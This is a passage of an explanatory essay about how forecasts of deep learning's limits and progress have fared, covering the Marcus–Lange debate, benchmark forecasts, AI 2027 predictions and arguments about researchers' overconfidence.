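It's less clear whether the main forecast has failed. Today's leading systems are still deep networks, but many also run code, search the web or use proof checkers, which follow explicit rules. In a debate reported in MIT Technology Review's *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology's future* (2020), Marcus counted Google search as a working hybrid because it combined a database of facts with a neural network. Many current chatbots are hybrids in that sense too. His opponent, Danny Lange of the software company Unity, cared about whether engineers put the intelligence into a system or the system learns it. The believers were right by Lange's standard, because networks learn when and how to use these tools.

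### Limitations on Cremer's list

Several of the limitations that Cremer's experts named in 2019 and 2020 are also now outdated, though the experts gave no dates for them. One was that networks could not construct or take apart sentences according to grammatical rules. Language models now write grammatical prose in many languages. One prepared interview question was why machines could not yet write the discussion section of a scientific paper, which they can now do.

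Planning is harder to judge. In May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. A system that could not plan would struggle to do this. But the reasoning models of 2025 still made mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi, where every step follows from a short rule. Adversarial attacks, also on Cremer's list, remain a problem.

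### Forecasts that data and scale would help

People who expected brittleness to end seldom said when. In the 2020 debate, Lange argued that most adversarial examples fooled only "weak computer-vision models" trained on 10 or 20 million images, and that far larger and more varied datasets would stop models from being fooled. Marcus had just said that a "purely data-driven" system would remain vulnerable because nobody can think of every case in advance.

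Marcus has been right so far. CLIP's large training set helped it handle new photographs but not adversarial attacks, and the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts a limit on robust accuracy even with unlimited computation. Lange didn't say how much data would be enough, so anyone who agrees with Lange can always answer that the datasets are still too small.

Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, made a bolder forecast in 2016, which Marcus quotes. Ng wrote that AI could probably automate, "either now or in the near future", any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Machines now do many such tasks, but people still recognise altered pictures more reliably than any network.

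Jacob Steinhardt is a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In August 2021 his group paid professional forecasters to predict what the best results on four benchmarks would be by 30 June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
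| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robust accuracy was the only one of the four to fall short of its forecast, which it did not pass until 2023. Results on mathematics and exam questions were above the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters were professionals with money at stake rather than committed believers or sceptics, but they too underestimated how capable networks would become and overestimated how robust they would be. Carlini had also overestimated robustness when he extended the trend up to 2020.

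Later forecasts about ability have been too high as well as too low. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this forecast as false.

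OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). McLau was wrong by less than nine months. Most experts had expected a longer wait. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve it, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

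Expertise does not seem to help much with forecasts like these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions about AI and other risks. Experts in the relevant subjects and superforecasters did about equally well.

### People who moved and people who did not

Steinhardt changed his mind in public. He had expected the mathematics benchmark to stay hard, and when he saw in 2021 that forecasters expected models to score more than 50% by 2025, he called it "a big update for me". The models reached that score three years early. The robustness result also worried him, because it suggested that safety was improving more slowly than ability.

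Forecasters have since revised their views in both directions. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, was the most conservative contributor to *AI 2027* and had found the scenario far-fetched. A year later it wrote that many of the specific predictions seemed "scarily close to our reality". During 2025, however, some of the other contributors had moved their own dates for an AI that outperforms the best engineers later, one of them to about 2032. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reported that a forecast about software tasks made in January 2026 already looked too cautious by early March.

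All these people revised how fast they expected progress to be. It is harder to find anyone who changed their mind about the method itself. Hinton, who had said in 2012 that networks only needed to become bigger and faster, came close in 2017. In a paper that Marcus quotes, he and two co-authors warned that convolutional networks might face "exponential inefficiencies that may lead to their demise", because they generalised poorly to objects seen from new viewpoints. But Hinton proposed replacing them with another kind of neural network, so he had lost confidence in one design while still believing in learning from data.

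Preetum Nakkiran, who had found in 2019 that some adversarial examples were bugs rather than features, told Goldblum and colleagues that the understanding of deep learning had advanced, but in a less "formal, quantitative, provable, and prescriptive" way than he had hoped.

Marcus has been consistent. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning might be approaching a wall, "much as I anticipated earlier", referring to a 2012 article, and he held the same view in the 2020 debate. He never wanted to abandon deep learning, which he called "one tool among many". François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, took a similar view at about the same time. In *The limitations of deep learning*, he cited adversarial examples as evidence that people are wrong to credit such models with understanding.

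### Did past success make researchers dismiss criticism?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer one explanation for why believers in deep learning did not change their minds. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* they argue that neural network researchers heard for decades what their method could not do, and then proved the sceptics wrong. When someone now tells these researchers that AI can't reliably predict crime or job performance, they tend to assume the critic is another uninformed outsider who will soon be corrected. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the field's story that it was unfairly neglected has encouraged an "us-versus-them mentality".

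Some behaviour fits this account. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* describes a debate over whether deep learning had become a kind of alchemy, with too little scientific rigour. LeCun spent his time recounting a long history of successes. These successes are a good answer to the claim that networks can't recognise objects, but they don't address a complaint about rigour.

The survey by Michael and colleagues partly answers the charge of overconfidence. If only 17% of language researchers thought scaling would be enough, most of the field was not overconfident in that way, and its loudest members may have given critics the wrong impression. But 73% of the respondents worked in universities, while Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about people who build and promote the technology. Leaders of AI companies have been more confident than the average researcher. Barfield, reporting for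 the news agency AFP, contrasted the AAAI survey with a statement by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AGI "could come as early as 2026".

If critics have repeatedly said that networks would never handle grammar or common sense, and networks then did, it is reasonable to give less weight to the next claim of the same kind. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this reasoning doesn't extend to every kind of claim. Whether someone will commit a crime may depend on events that no dataset contains. The record on robustness is also different, because most defences against adversarial examples failed soon after publication.

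Narayanan and Kapoor later corrected part of their article. They had written that leading researchers were surprised to hear that AI struggles to predict the future. They changed this to say that researchers are surprised by how low the accuracy is and how hard it is to beat simple statistical methods. They also added others' objection that the lack of interest in neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s was a sensible response to the evidence of the time. If so, colleagues who doubted the researchers who persisted were not being unfair, even though those researchers were right about the method.

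Some skeptics also dismiss the other side. The same article says discussion of AGI "has lost touch with reality" and dismisses without argument the view that existing methods need only more hardware.
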